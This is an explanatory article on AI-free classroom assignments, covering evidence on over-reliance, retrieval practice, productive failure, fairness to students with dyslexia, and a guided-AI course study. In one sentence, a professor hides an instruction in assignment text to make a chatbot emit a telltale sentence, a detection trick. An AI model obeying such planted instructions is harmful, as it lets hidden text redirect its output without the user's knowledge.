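# AI-free class assignments as a safeguard for independent problem-solving and for human oversight of AI

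## What an AI-free class assignment is and what it is meant to protect

An AI-free class assignment is work that students do in the classroom, under a teacher's supervision and without generative AI (software such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text or code on request). University teachers turned to such assignments after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and take-home essays stopped being good evidence of who had written them. Some of these teachers now also claim that students who regularly write or solve problems alone will stay able to do so, even if they use AI for the rest of their work.

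Marino's *What happens when a course goes from using AI to unplugged* describes one such course, an advanced writing class at the University of Southern California. For five weeks the students had no computers or phones in class. They wrote a researched essay by hand in composition notebooks over five class sessions, and they were free to cross out paragraphs, draw arrows, and talk to the teacher or each other. Marino commented on these drafts but did not grade them. The students later revised the essay on a computer for a final portfolio. In the last part of the course they decided for themselves how much AI to use, though they could not have it generate the paper outright.

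Donovan's *Experiencing Revision (and Writing) in the Classroom* describes a first-year course at the University of Virginia that kept revision in the classroom as well. After hearing from their teacher and classmates, students cut up their handwritten drafts and taped in new passages. A philosophy professor profiled by Indiana University (2025) has students type their essays over several class sessions, in a browser that opens only the course readings and similar material. These courses all use AI-free sessions, supervised periods in which people work without generative AI. Such sessions don't require pen and paper, and a teacher could run one just as well for a mathematics problem or a short computer program.

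### Practice and grading

Teachers distinguish between formative and summative assignments. Formative work mainly gives students practice and feedback, and it counts little or not at all toward the grade. Summative work certifies what students have learned, usually through a grade that counts. Either kind can be handwritten, as with Marino's notebook drafts, which are formative, and a pen-and-paper final exam, which is summative. The University of Chicago's teaching guide *Using In-Class Writing to Promote and Assess Learning* makes a similar distinction. Free-writing and short responses serve mostly to promote learning, while graded in-class essays have to meet a higher standard. The two purposes overlap, since students also learn something by preparing for a graded essay.

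Teachers likewise have two reasons for excluding AI. One is grading integrity, because they want to know whose work they are marking. *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact* (Whitford, 2026) reports on the student newspaper's survey of more than 460 Harvard professors. Nearly nine in ten had received work that they knew or believed came from AI, and only 64 percent felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell AI work from students' own. The Indiana philosopher tried to measure AI use in his class by hiding an instruction in the assignment text that would make a chatbot produce a telltale sentence. Using this and other checks, and counting only the obvious cases, he found that about one paper in six relied heavily on AI.

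The other reason is to make the student practise, and it would apply even without grades. Nobody would then need to know who wrote an essay, but a student who had a chatbot write it would still have missed the practice.

In real classrooms the two reasons overlap. Angie Berkley, a lecturer profiled in a University of Michigan article, has students answer low-stakes prompts by hand at least once a week. She started this to get a sample of each student's natural voice, as a precaution against AI-written papers. The students liked it, and Berkley came to value it because it slowed them down and gave them time to reflect.

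The two reasons still call for different designs, so a teacher needs to know which one an assignment is meant to serve. One or two supervised pieces a term may be enough to establish what a student's own writing looks like. Practice takes repetition and comments, and a teacher can judge whether it worked only by what students can later do on their own. A course can therefore fully protect grading integrity without improving students' ability to think unaided.

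### How common the practice is

At Stanford University, some of the demand came from students. Weiner (2026), in *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies*, reported in October that students in a mandatory general-education programme had proposed reading quizzes when asked how to reduce AI use on assignments. According to Jay Hamilton, the vice provost for undergraduate education, they wanted "low-stakes, understanding checks every week". The programme has since added the quizzes to one course, and another will have students write responses to prompts in class this winter. Hamilton did not say how many students made the request. Their stated aim was to show that they had been doing the work, so the request was closer to grading integrity than to practice, even though the quizzes carry little weight.

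Harvard has moved in the same direction. In the September 2026 survey that Whitford reports, about a quarter of professors prohibited all AI use in class, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and the share who permitted it entirely fell from 8 to 4 percent. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026), an analysis of 4,300 syllabi, also found professors increasingly restricting AI and in-class devices. Responses across higher education are more mixed. D2L's *How Faculty Respond to AI in Assessment Is Defining Student Outcomes*, a survey summary on the website of a company that sells learning software, reports that 23 percent of teachers went back to proctored (supervised) formats, 24 percent redesigned their assessments around AI, and 54 percent had not changed much.

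None of these figures counts ungraded practice separately. A syllabus can ban AI but set aside no supervised time for students to work without it, and a proctored format is often an exam. The number of teachers who run AI-free sessions mainly for practice is unknown.

Universities are also still deciding which abilities to protect this way. Stanford Report's *Stanford invests $10 million to rethink majors for the AI age* (2026) announced grants of up to $750,000 for departments that redesign their majors. Part of the work is deciding when a course should exclude AI and what students should be able to do without a chatbot.

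### Over-reliance and unaided performance

The worry behind the practice reason is over-reliance. People over-rely on AI when they ask for or accept its output where they needed to do or check the work themselves, whether to learn something or to get a correct result. Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026), conducted with the American Association of Colleges and Universities, found that 95 percent of faculty feared over-reliance among their students. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College, and 92 percent of them said that using AI harms writing skills. Both surveys collected opinions and did not test anyone's skill. The Dartmouth students also thought their peers were much more likely than themselves to use AI in harmful ways, which is a reason to be careful with what people report about themselves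 or their peers.

Much AI use is not over-reliance. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon contrast students who have AI generate practice quizzes with students who paste in its answers and barely think about them. The timing of the help may matter too. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of how students work with a chatbot, distinguishes asking it for a first draft from asking it to improve something the student has already made. Marino's course applied the same distinction by requiring students to produce their own draft before using AI on it.

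Psychologists use a broader term, cognitive offloading, for handing a mental task to a tool such as a shopping list or a calculator. Whether this hinders learning depends on the task. A chemistry student loses little by using a calculator for long division, but a child who is learning long division loses the whole lesson. A single request to a chatbot can hand over every part of an assignment, including the choice of argument and the wording that the teacher wanted the student to struggle with.

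A German instructor at Cornell University has students write on manual typewriters once a semester, partly to make visible their unaided performance, meaning how well they do a task when no AI is available. *Meet a professor fed up with AI slop* (Gecker, 2026) quotes the instructor's question about suspiciously perfect homework: "Could you produce it without your computer?"

Work done with AI is poor evidence of what a person can do alone, because the finished product mixes the person's contribution with the tool's. Suppose that one student would score 45 alone and 85 with a chatbot, while another would score 80 alone and 87 with it. Their homework would look almost identical, and the 35-point gap would appear only when they worked without the chatbot. Homework averages can therefore rise while skill falls, without the teacher or the students noticing. In *More on AI in the Writing Classroom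 (Fall 2025 Experiment)*, Donahoe (2025) describes a class in which about three-quarters of the students chose a track that allowed some AI. Donahoe worried that they might not be able to tell what helped them produce a polished paper from what helped them learn to write, but later found the fear mostly unfounded, partly because many of those students hardly used AI.

There are signs of such a gap in practice. Hamilton told Weiner that problem set scores at Stanford had risen while final exam scores had fallen. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example from a workshop of computing teachers. In a systems programming course with 700 students, the instructor replaced the usual final assignment with an open-ended project and graded a written explanation and a video instead of the code. About half the class met or exceeded expectations,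 but failure rates on the in-person tests rose. The instructor thought the students had fooled themselves into believing they were learning, and did not attribute the failures to cheating.

Both reports fit the idea that AI help hides missing skill, but they are weak evidence for it. Hamilton gave no figures, and also said that students were going to fewer office hours, which could lower exam scores by itself. The programming course had changed its project and its grading, which could also have affected the results. Akbar and colleagues say that nothing in their account was measured or controlled.

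### Gaining a skill, losing one, and judging a case

Skill formation is acquiring an ability for the first time, while skill loss is the decline of an existing ability through disuse. A first-year student who has never built an argument without a chatbot may not learn to do so. A lawyer who has drafted contracts for twenty years and now only edits AI drafts may lose the ability to draft them, though that much practice could preserve it for a long time.

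Evidence about whether AI keeps beginners from forming a skill does not settle whether it causes experts to lose one, though people often treat the two as one problem. To study formation, researchers can teach some beginners with AI and others without it, then compare what they can do afterwards. To study loss, they have to find people who are already competent and measure their skill before and after a period of working with AI. The remedies might also differ. A beginner may need many hours of unaided practice with a teacher's comments, while an expert might need only an occasional refresher.

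People with the necessary skill can also fail to catch an AI's mistake. A doctor who reads scans well may go along with the AI's wrong verdict because it came first and seemed plausible, even though the doctor could have reached the right answer alone. Changing the order of work might help, though more practice would not obviously do so. For instance, a rule could require the doctor to write down a judgement before seeing the AI's.

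### Why this matters for human oversight

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's work and can detect and correct its errors. For example, a programmer might review AI-written code before it goes live, or an editor might check an AI summary against the original. Oversight requires reviewers who can recognise errors. A reviewer who cannot tell good code from bad may read every line and still approve code with errors in it.

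The programming course that Akbar and colleagues describe shows how this can fail. When the instructor finally looked at the students' code, it was immediately clear that it was poor and did not meet the specification. But the instructor doubted that the teaching assistants would have noticed without significant training. If the assistants had been the only check, the bad code would probably have passed.

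A checker doesn't always need to be able to do the whole job alone. Many people who can't translate can tell when a translation reads badly, and a programmer can run tests on code that would have taken weeks to write. The amount of unaided skill a checker needs probably varies a good deal from task to task, and much of the case for extending classroom practice to workplaces depends on how much is needed.

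### Two questions, and how to test them

AI-free assignments raise two questions. The first is whether regular supervised work without AI leaves students better able to think and solve problems unaided when they use AI for the rest of their work. The second is whether a similar stage without AI would preserve the judgement of workers who use it and have to catch its mistakes. A good result for students would be encouraging for workers but would not settle the second question, because students are mostly forming skills while experienced workers are trying to keep theirs. A worker can also have the skill and still defer to the AI in a particular case.

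The best evidence on both comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers use chance to decide who works with AI and who works without it. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference larger than luck would explain probably comes from the AI. Comparing students who chose AI with students who avoided it would mislead, because the two groups may have differed in ability or motivation from the start. To answer the questions above, researchers need to test both groups later without AI, because scores from a session in which one group still had the tool mostly reflect the tool's help.

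Experiments use different tests, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size, written d or SD. The calculation takes the average score of one group, subtracts the average of the other, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and one group averages 3 points more than the other, the effect size d is 0.2. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, an average student in the higher-scoring group does better than about 58 percent of the other group. When d is 0.5, that rises to about 69 percent. Small experiments can produce large values of d by chance, so the number of participants matters as much as the value of d.

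## The case for starting unaided under supervision

Teachers who want students to begin without AI usually argue that writing helps people work out their ideas. "Writing is thinking," the McGill University historian Edward Dunsworth argued in Active History's *On Generative AI in the Classroom* (2025). A lecture or chapter seems straightforward until its author starts writing and finds the gaps. A response on the same website, *Relevance and Resistance* (2025), applied this to coursework: "the outcome of the essay is far less important than the process". On this view, AI attracts students because it lets them write in two hours an essay that ought to take two days, but they skip the work that teaches them.

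Proponents argue that people learn to build an argument or debug a program by doing it, and that they learn most from the parts they find hard. At home, a chatbot can do those parts for them, and afterwards neither the teacher nor the student can easily tell how much it did. In a supervised room, the student has to do them. *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a computer science instructor who concluded that "if you want people to think, you have to do it in class". Proponents put the session at the start of a task because that is when a student decides what to argue or how to break up a problem. AI can then help improve a plan the student already has and can defend.

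Few proponents want to ban AI altogether. In *What Happens to Expertise When Students Skip the Struggle?*, Furze (2026) calls blanket bans impractical and often counterproductive, and argues more narrowly that novices are more likely to over-rely on a chatbot and lose more when they do. Students who know a subject well can judge and improve its output, but Furze says they need it least. A business school dean, writing in UNSW BusinessThink's *What can we learn from monasteries about AI and learning?*, wants learning to happen both in a "monastery" without AI and in a "starship" full of it.

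The argument depends on four claims about how people learn: that recalling and producing material strengthens memory, that trying and failing to solve a problem prepares a learner for the explanation, that unaided work corrects a false sense of mastery, and that working through difficulty builds persistence. Psychologists studied most of these claims long before chatbots existed. Their results can show whether these effects exist, but not how much of the benefit remains when students do the rest of their work with AI.

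### Recalling and producing material

People remember material better after recalling it than after reading it again, which psychologists call the testing effect. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had participants read one passage twice, and read another passage once and then take a test on it. A week later the participants recalled the tested passage substantially better. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning*, pooled 222 studies from real classrooms, with 48,478 students, and found that quizzing raised achievement by g = 0.499. (Hedges' g is the effect size d with a correction for small samples, so this is about half a standard deviation.)

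People also remember material better when they produce it than when they read it, which is known as the generation effect. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had people either read pairs of related words or work out the second word from a cue such as its first letter. People remembered the words they had worked out better than the ones they had read. Bertsch and colleagues (2007) found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 86 studies.

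How much a class gains depends on what the students would otherwise have done. Yang and colleagues found an effect of 0.61 when the comparison group did nothing further with the material, and 0.33 when it reread the material. Against other active work, such as taking notes, summarising or drawing concept maps, the effect was only about 0.10, which could be due to chance. A student who would have pasted the assignment into a chatbot is closest to the group that did nothing, so has much to gain from an AI-free session, but one who would have written the essay alone anyway may gain very little.

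Of the 573 effects that Yang and colleagues collected, 270 came from multiple-choice quizzes and only two from short essays. But quizzing raised scores on problem-solving exams (0.45) and on material that the quizzes had not covered (0.32), so the benefit extends beyond memorised facts. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites another meta-analysis, which found that retrieval practice had an effect of 0.40 on transfer, the use of knowledge in a new setting. Transfer does not always occur, though, and probably depends on the type of material.

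Grades don't seem to be necessary. Yang and colleagues found similar effects for low-stakes and high-stakes quizzes (0.48 and 0.44). Another meta-analysis, by Sotola and Crede, covered 52 studies and 7,864 students and also linked regular low-stakes quizzes to better results, according to Teacher Toolkit's *Do low-stakes tests actually improve learning in real-world classrooms?* (2024).

There is less support for the idea that a session works because it is hard. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and harder but leave a stronger memory. On this theory, retrieving something that has begun to fade strengthens it more than repeating it while it is fresh, so harder quizzes should help more than easy ones. But Yang and colleagues found that students gained as much from recognising the right answer as from recalling it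 (0.52 in both cases). A teacher therefore can't assume that making a session harder, for example by having students write by hand against the clock, makes it better.

### Failing before the explanation

Productive failure is a teaching method in which students attempt a problem before anyone shows them how to solve it. Kapur (2014), in *Productive Failure in Learning Math*, tested it in two randomised experiments. Some students first tried to invent a measure of how consistently footballers score goals, and then had a lesson on variance. Others had the lesson first. Both groups learned to do the calculation, but the students who had struggled first understood the concept better and applied it more successfully to new problems. A likely reason is that the failed attempt shows students where their ideas are wrong or incomplete, so they notice how the lesson corrects them.

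Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies and found an average effect size of 0.36 in favour of attempting the problem first. The effect was larger, up to 0.58, when teachers followed the method closely. The results favoured teaching first for children in second to fifth grade and for general skills that are not tied to one subject. The second result is a difficulty for advocates of AI-free sessions, because thinking for oneself is a very general skill.

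Asking a quick question before the lesson helps much less. In the classroom studies, quizzes before teaching had an effect of 0.19, compared with 0.54 for quizzes after it. *Prequestions do not enhance the benefits of retrieval in a STEM classroom* concludes that such questions help less in classes than in the laboratory, and advises teachers who are short of time to save practice questions for after the lesson. An unaided draft is a longer attempt than a prequestion, and students usually write it after some teaching, so neither line of research fits it exactly.

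Feedback matters whatever the format. Yang and colleagues found an effect of 0.54 for quizzes with corrective feedback and 0.37 for quizzes without it. If nobody comments on a supervised essay, the student makes the failed attempt without getting the explanation.

### Correcting a false sense of mastery

Gu and colleagues interviewed 13 computer science instructors at nine US institutions, and five of them had students who believed they had mastered material when they hadn't. One said that AI "fools students into thinking they know more than they do". A student asks AI for a program, understands each line of the result, and concludes that they could have written it. Another instructor had students who earned full marks on assignments and 10 percent on a test. Proponents of AI-free sessions want students to discover these gaps in the third week of term, when they still have time to close them.

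People also misjudge their own learning when they aren't using AI. Roediger and Karpicke's participants wrongly expected to remember the reread passage better than the tested one. Rhodes and Tauber (2011), in *The Influence of Delaying Judgments of Learning on Metacognitive Accuracy*, combined experiments in which people predicted which items they would later remember. Predictions made after a delay, when the answer was no longer fresh in mind, were much more accurate than those made straight after studying (g = 0.93). This supports the idea that trying to recall something is a better guide to what one has learned than a feeling of familiarity. But these were mostly simple memory tasks, and judging whether one will remember a word is very different from judging whether one can write an essay.

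Students who discover a weakness may not know what to do about it. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants tried both rereading and testing, then chose one for a new passage. Most chose rereading, although those who chose testing remembered more. Gu and colleagues raise the same problem with strict exams, because a student who fails after relying on AI may not know a better way to study.

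### Building persistence

The evidence for persistence is the weakest of the four. One instructor told Gu and colleagues that students who hit an error in their code now ask AI for the answer before trying to debug it themselves. Proponents hope supervised sessions will reverse this habit. A student who has been stuck for twenty minutes and then found a way forward should be more willing to keep going next time.

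Eisenberger (1992) proposes in *Learned Industriousness* that when effort on one task is rewarded, effort itself becomes less unpleasant, and people put more of it into other tasks. If the theory is right, students need to succeed at something during supervised, unaided sessions, or at least soon afterwards, and a run of failures could do harm.

The classroom evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues describe a course in which attendance stayed at about 90 percent in a section with daily quizzes but fell from about 90 to 66 percent in a section without them. In a two-semester physiology course, quizzes improved exam results in the first semester but not in the second, perhaps because students had grown used to them. Neither study measured how long students worked on a hard problem before asking for help.

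### How teachers do it

Most of the instructors whom Gu and colleagues interviewed had changed their grading to protect its integrity. Nine of the 13 had adopted paper exams in some form, and six gave exams more weight. In one data structures course, exams made up 65 percent of the grade and programming assignments 30 percent. In another course, students had to score above 50 percent on their combined exams to pass. One instructor with test anxiety disliked giving closed-book exams but saw no other way to find out what students had learned.

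A few of the instructors Gu and colleagues interviewed used supervised work as practice. Four gave low-stakes tests in class. In one of these courses, students who struggled had a week to go over the questions with the teaching staff and try again, so someone who had over-relied on AI could still recover. Three other instructors gave feedback at several points during an open-ended project. Gu and colleagues recommend more formative work of this kind, but they interviewed only instructors and have no data on whether it helped students learn.

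One instructor pointed out that students with a pen-and-paper final need three to five chances to practise on paper during the term. Yang and colleagues' figures support this, since quizzes helped more when their format matched the exam's (0.53, against 0.40 when the formats differed).

Some computing teachers at a workshop described by Akbar and colleagues require students to begin without AI in courses on machine learning and evolutionary computing (algorithms modelled on natural selection). Others use a flipped classroom, where students cover the lecture material in their own time and work on assignments in class under supervision. This frees class time for AI-free tasks that would not otherwise fit. The participants had suggestions for distance students, who have no supervised classroom, but no experience to report.

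Dunsworth (2026), in *Teaching Against AI*, describes a much lighter version in a McGill course on historical method. Students spent the first ten minutes of ten classes responding to a prompt with pen and paper. They could write as much or as little as they liked, and it did not have to be brilliant. They still wrote essays at home. Dunsworth thinks the low-tech methods made students more likely to talk to each other and take part, but the students doubted the exercise had improved their writing. It gave them only 100 minutes of practice over the term, so a large improvement would have been surprising.

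Elizabeth Geballe, a literature professor whom Indiana University profiled, went further and dropped take-home papers. Her students write single-draft essays in about 30 minutes, mostly by hand. One prompt asked them to rewrite the murder scene from *Crime and Punishment* as slapstick comedy. Geballe finds critical thinking in these essays, though they are less developed than the take-home papers.

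### One possible design

A teacher could combine these elements into a cycle that runs four times a term. Suppose a history class has been reading about Chicago's growth, and the teacher asks whether railways caused it or followed it. Students have 50 minutes to write a draft, with their notes but without AI. One student argues that railways caused the growth because the population rose sharply once the lines arrived. Within a week the teacher returns the draft with a comment pointing out that the city was already growing quickly before its first railway opened in 1848, and asking what shows that the railways were responsible.

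The student revises the essay at home and may now use AI, perhaps to look for more objections or to tighten the prose. In a later class, again without AI, the teacher gives each student a short question about their own argument. This student has to say which piece of evidence would weaken the argument most if it were false.

To write the draft, the student has to recall the reading and commit to a claim before getting any help. The teacher's comment then provides the explanation that productive failure requires. The closing question tests whether the student still understands the argument after revising it with AI. It should ask for something new, because some teachers at the computing workshop had seen students do well in oral exams by carefully studying work that AI had written for them. Others at the workshop recommended having students extend or change their work as well as explain it.

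Some teachers already use parts of this cycle. In *The A.I.-Resistant Classroom, Part III*, a teacher describes how students write a first draft in a 50-minute class, receive comments, and then type it up and revise it. Essays that need sources get two class periods. Duke Kunshan University's *Apply AI-proof / technology-free teaching methods to respond to AI* describes a course in which the supervised writing comes last. Students receive comments on a draft, submit a final version, and then write the essay by hand in the exam period. This order checks what students can do at the end, but it cannot ensure that they worked out the original argument themselves.

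Class time is an obvious cost. Unpublished's *I Thought My Colleague Was a Traitor* reports the view of an instructor named McDonnell that a twelve-week writing course cannot spare so much time for watching students work. The cost is easy to calculate for a course with two 75-minute meetings a week:

class time = 12 × 2 × 75 = 1,800 minutes

drafting sessions = 4 × 50 = 200 minutes, or 11 percent

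If each closing question takes another ten minutes, the total rises to 240 minutes, or 13 percent. That is a little more than three full meetings, which many courses could probably spare.

Marking may be the tighter limit. At ten minutes a draft, commenting on each round takes five hours for a class of 30 and more than 33 hours for a class of 200. Akbar and colleagues report that almost every remedy the workshop discussed worked in small classes but less well in large ones.

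McDonnell also worries about students with disabilities, who may need extra time or a computer and could feel singled out. Dunsworth's laptop policy suggests a partial answer. Any student can arrange to use a laptop in class by meeting with the professor, so using one does not reveal a disability.

### What happens when students go home

The obvious objection is that students will write unaided in class when they have to and return to AI as soon as they leave. Madeleine Link, a teaching assistant at the University of Toronto, gives an example in the Canadian Historical Association's *Analog Teaching in the Age of "AI"*. Link made 80 booklets for short writing exercises, which students did almost every week, hoping that they would gain confidence in their own abilities and avoid AI on the final essay. Link concluded that many had used it anyway, although there was no way to be sure, and that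 these were often students who had done respectable work in class.

Proponents reply that they never expected to control what happens at home. Nine of the instructors in Gu and colleagues' study considered AI rules infeasible to enforce. Dunsworth opened the McGill course with a pair of essays for and against AI in history teaching, which the class then discussed. The aim was for students to reflect on what historians do and how AI might support or challenge it, not to persuade them. Trinidad (2026), in *How I used chalk and paper to win back students' attention*, assigns handwritten notes on the reading as homework and admits that AI might write them, but adds that students then at least have to copy out its output.

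Link would run the exercise again but tie the booklets more closely to the final essay, so that students did crucial preparation without AI. The original booklets were not directly related to the essay, and a student could start it with nothing prepared. Under the four-step design, a student would go home with a draft and a teacher's comments. The student could still discard both and ask a chatbot for a new essay, but would then have to answer a question in class about an unfamiliar argument.

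Proponents can also argue that practice is valuable whatever students do afterwards. Link compares it to lifting weights, because nobody has to do a deadlift in the street, but the muscles help with carrying groceries. The comparison raises the question of how much training is enough. If a student spends six hours a week on coursework at home, the four drafting sessions amount to less than 5 percent of that time. Only experiments comparing different amounts and orders of unaided and AI-assisted work can show whether so little unaided practice can preserve an ability.

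## The case for guided AI use instead of AI-free sessions

Critics of AI-free sessions generally still want students to do their own thinking. Many would keep long assignments at home and allow AI there, within limits that the teacher explains and checks. They argue that supervised writing takes time from more valuable work, that teachers can find out how a student worked without being in the room, and that graduates will need to use AI well.

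### What a timed draft cannot train

Genovese (2026), in *The Cures for AI Are Killing Us*, imagines an English department choosing its graduate students in 2030. The applicants wrote their samples without AI, but the arguments falter after a few pages, and each sample reads like several short pieces strung together. Genovese blames the assignments that professors now use to keep AI out, such as 30-minute handwritten drafts and journals, because students who practise only short pieces will not learn to build a long argument.

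A long paper requires work that hardly comes up in 50 minutes. The student has to find sources, decide which to trust, and keep a claim consistent over fifteen pages. A source found in the second week may undermine that claim, and the student may then have to cut several finished pages. In a timed draft, it makes sense to pick a position that is easy to defend and stick to it.

In The Point's *Edu Ex Machina*, a student describes the effect of replacing essays with quizzes in one course and a final paper with a supervised exam in another. Nobody asked the student "to formulate a thought for longer than a couple of hours", and the student's in-class essays grew more superficial as the student learned that lapses in argument went unpunished.

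*L2 Writing in Test and Non-test Situations* (Khuder and Harwood, 2015) examines how writing changes under time pressure. Ten postgraduates each wrote two essays in a second language, one in 40 minutes without any resources and one with unlimited time and the internet. Keystroke logs and screen recordings showed that, when timed, they spent proportionally more effort putting ideas into words and making surface corrections, and less evaluating and revising meaning. Experienced teachers scored the untimed essays 0.8 points higher on average, though internet access may account for some of that difference.

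Other studies have found mixed results on how much the time limit matters. Khuder and Harwood describe a 1990 experiment by Kroll in which 25 students wrote two essays at home over 14 days and two in class in an hour, and the quality did not differ significantly. But Lee, Lim and Basse (2021), in *The Effect of Additional Time on the Quality of Argumentation*, found that 32 adult learners of English argued significantly better in 45 minutes than in 30. The strongest writers used the extra time to address different sides of the issue. All these studies rated single essays and did not test whether years of short drafts leave students worse at long papers, so Genovese's 2030 scenario is still a guess.

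Teachers who favour unaided work can accept most of this argument, because Genovese mainly objects to replacing the take-home essay. They can have students write the first draft of a long essay in an AI-free session, as in Marino's course. Genovese's objection still applies to courses that have dropped long papers altogether. But keeping the take-home paper doesn't ensure that students practise sustained argument, since a chatbot can write it for them.

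### Whether timed handwriting is fair

Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback* (2026) reports that critics of blue books, the booklets used for handwritten exams, say they put multilingual writers and students with disabilities at a massive disadvantage. The format is also unfamiliar to many other students. KQED describes Coupet, a professor who brought back blue books in the 2024–25 school year and found that the overwhelming majority of his students had never taken a handwritten exam in college.

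The evidence on dyslexia partly supports the critics. Stuart and Barnett (2023), in *Assessing writing skills in Higher Education*, compared 28 students with dyslexia with 28 students without it, matched for age and gender. In a ten-minute handwriting task, the students with dyslexia wrote 23 words a minute and the others 26 (d = 0.55). At that pace, the students with dyslexia would be 150 words behind after a 50-minute session. Their writing was also rated lower in quality (d = 0.81), even though the rater read typed transcripts and so could not penalize poor handwriting.

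However, Sumner and Connelly (2020), in *Writing and Revision Strategies of Students with and without Dyslexia*, found no difference in speed or length between 32 students with dyslexia and 32 without, though those with dyslexia made more spelling errors and received lower ratings. A possible explanation, from *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language*, is that adults with dyslexia may show fewer problems when a task is short, simple and free of time pressure. If so, the time limit may disadvantage these students as much as handwriting does, and letting them type would not be enough.

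The case for second-language writers is less certain. Studies by Khuder and Harwood and by Lee and colleagues show that these writers can do better with more time, but neither study included native speakers, who might have gained just as much.

Defenders of AI-free sessions reply that these problems are much worse in an exam than in formative work. A slow writer doesn't lose marks on an ungraded draft and can continue it in the next session, as Marino's students did. The teacher can also let everyone type. But a student who finishes only half a draft still gets less practice and has less for the teacher to comment on. The reply also doesn't help people who study remotely. Axios reports that more than half of students now take at least one online course, and many of these courses have no common meeting time when a teacher could supervise students.

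### Making the work visible

Some teachers would rather watch how a take-home essay develops than move it into the classroom. Gortmaker (2026), in *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, uses Process Feedback, a free browser extension that analyses how a student drafted and revised a text in Google Docs. A pasted essay appears all at once, while someone composing an essay might write a few sentences, stop, delete one, and go back to change an earlier paragraph.

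Gortmaker still assigns take-home essays in small seminars and a 70-student lecture course, and uses the records to grade and to talk with students about how they write. Draftback and Turnitin Clarity are similar tools. Gortmaker trusts AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, only for a basic check because their scores show little about how the student worked.

A student can cheat this system by having a chatbot write the essay and then retyping it. A careful cheat would add pauses and a few false starts, and an AI agent that can operate a browser could probably do the same. But retyping takes effort, and an essay typed straight through would look suspicious.

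It is harder to guard against students who let AI do the thinking before they start to type. The student in The Point says classmates commonly give a chatbot the assigned chapter and pass off its analysis as their own. They could then write every sentence themselves, and the record would look honest.

Other teachers grade how students handle AI output. Martins (2026), in *Assessing students' academic writing when AI can produce a first draft*, describes a writing course at Lund University in Sweden. On shorter tasks, students bold text copied from AI, italicise AI text they have meaningfully revised, and leave their own sentences unmarked. They also add comments explaining what they changed and why. On longer assignments, they attach an appendix that explains their prompts, reproduces the chatbot's raw text, and describes how they checked and edited it. Martins does not penalise students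 for using AI, but does penalise them for hiding it. Part of the grade depends on whether they can spot and fix fake references, misplaced confidence and incoherent framing.

Martins admits that students can lie about their work, but thinks they have little reason to when AI use carries no penalty. This seems too optimistic, because if the grade rewards good judgement, a student gains by presenting a chatbot's corrections as their own, and the chatbot can write the explanatory comments too. Martins's weekly seminars of five to seven people, where students have to explain how a paragraph developed, are probably better protection. Martins accepts that larger courses can't do this weekly, and suggests one such conversation per term.

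In *Don't Kill the Take-Home Paper*, Harvard student Isayan (2026) proposes assigning papers that chatbots write badly. These papers would start from material discussed in class and require an original hypothesis, and Isayan doubts that AI could earn an A on one. Relying on this is risky because AI models are improving quickly. Isayan suggests adding oral exams as a fallback and concedes that short reflections and summaries will no longer work as homework.

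Those who favour unaided work can point out that Martins and Isayan both end up relying on in-person conversations in which students explain themselves. If a course needs supervised time anyway, the teacher could use some of it for writing or solving problems. They can also object that a typing record does more to keep grading honest than to give students practice.

Supervision can also fail. Axios mentions that smart glasses could let students cheat in class, though cheating on an ungraded draft would gain them little. And a student who writes honestly at home gets practice at sustained argument that a short session can't provide.

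### Practice with the tools

Axios reports that many employers want graduates who are comfortable using AI. Dan Melzer, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that blue books are outdated given how people read and write outside universities. If students can learn to use AI well without losing any unaided ability, there is little need for AI-free sessions.

*Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of an antitrust economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst over a full semester. Rojas taught both, with the same slides, homework and exams. He encouraged the 29 students in the afternoon section to use AI for tasks such as brainstorming and revision, spent half of the first lecture showing them how, and required them to disclose their use. He barred the 28 students in the morning section from using AI and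 gave them a half-lecture on other ways to study. Both sections took two midterms on paper, without notes or technology.

The exam scores were similar. After adjusting for students' earlier grades, Rojas and colleagues estimated that the AI section scored 3.7 points higher on the first midterm and 0.2 points lower on the second, and chance could easily explain both differences. Students in the AI section reported spending less time on the course outside class, and Rojas concludes in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that "students did the same for less". The AI section also did much better on questions that students answered electronically during class.

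With only 57 students, though, similar scores are weak evidence that AI did no harm. The standard error of the second estimate was 2.4 points, which gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well:

−0.2 ± (2 × 2.4) = −5.0 to +4.6 points

Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so guided AI use could have lowered exam performance by 0.4 standard deviations without the study detecting it. That drop would be almost as large as the average benefit of classroom quizzes.

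Rojas and colleagues also did not randomly assign students to the sections. They gave AI to the afternoon section because the morning section had usually done slightly better in the past, which should have made the test conservative. But this time the afternoon students had slightly higher earlier grades, and only 24 percent of them had transferred from another college, compared with 50 percent of the morning students. Transfer students did worse on the second midterm. With only one section in each condition, any other difference between the groups could also be mistaken for an effect of AI.

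The ban did not keep AI out of the morning section, either. Homework was take-home essays, and Rojas writes that students in both sections used AI or other help on them. The study therefore compared permission and guidance with a ban that students could ignore. It provides some evidence that a teacher can permit AI without exam scores collapsing, but little evidence about what would happen if students worked without AI. Rojas asks whether the early gains will last or whether AI might weaken independent problem-solving over time.

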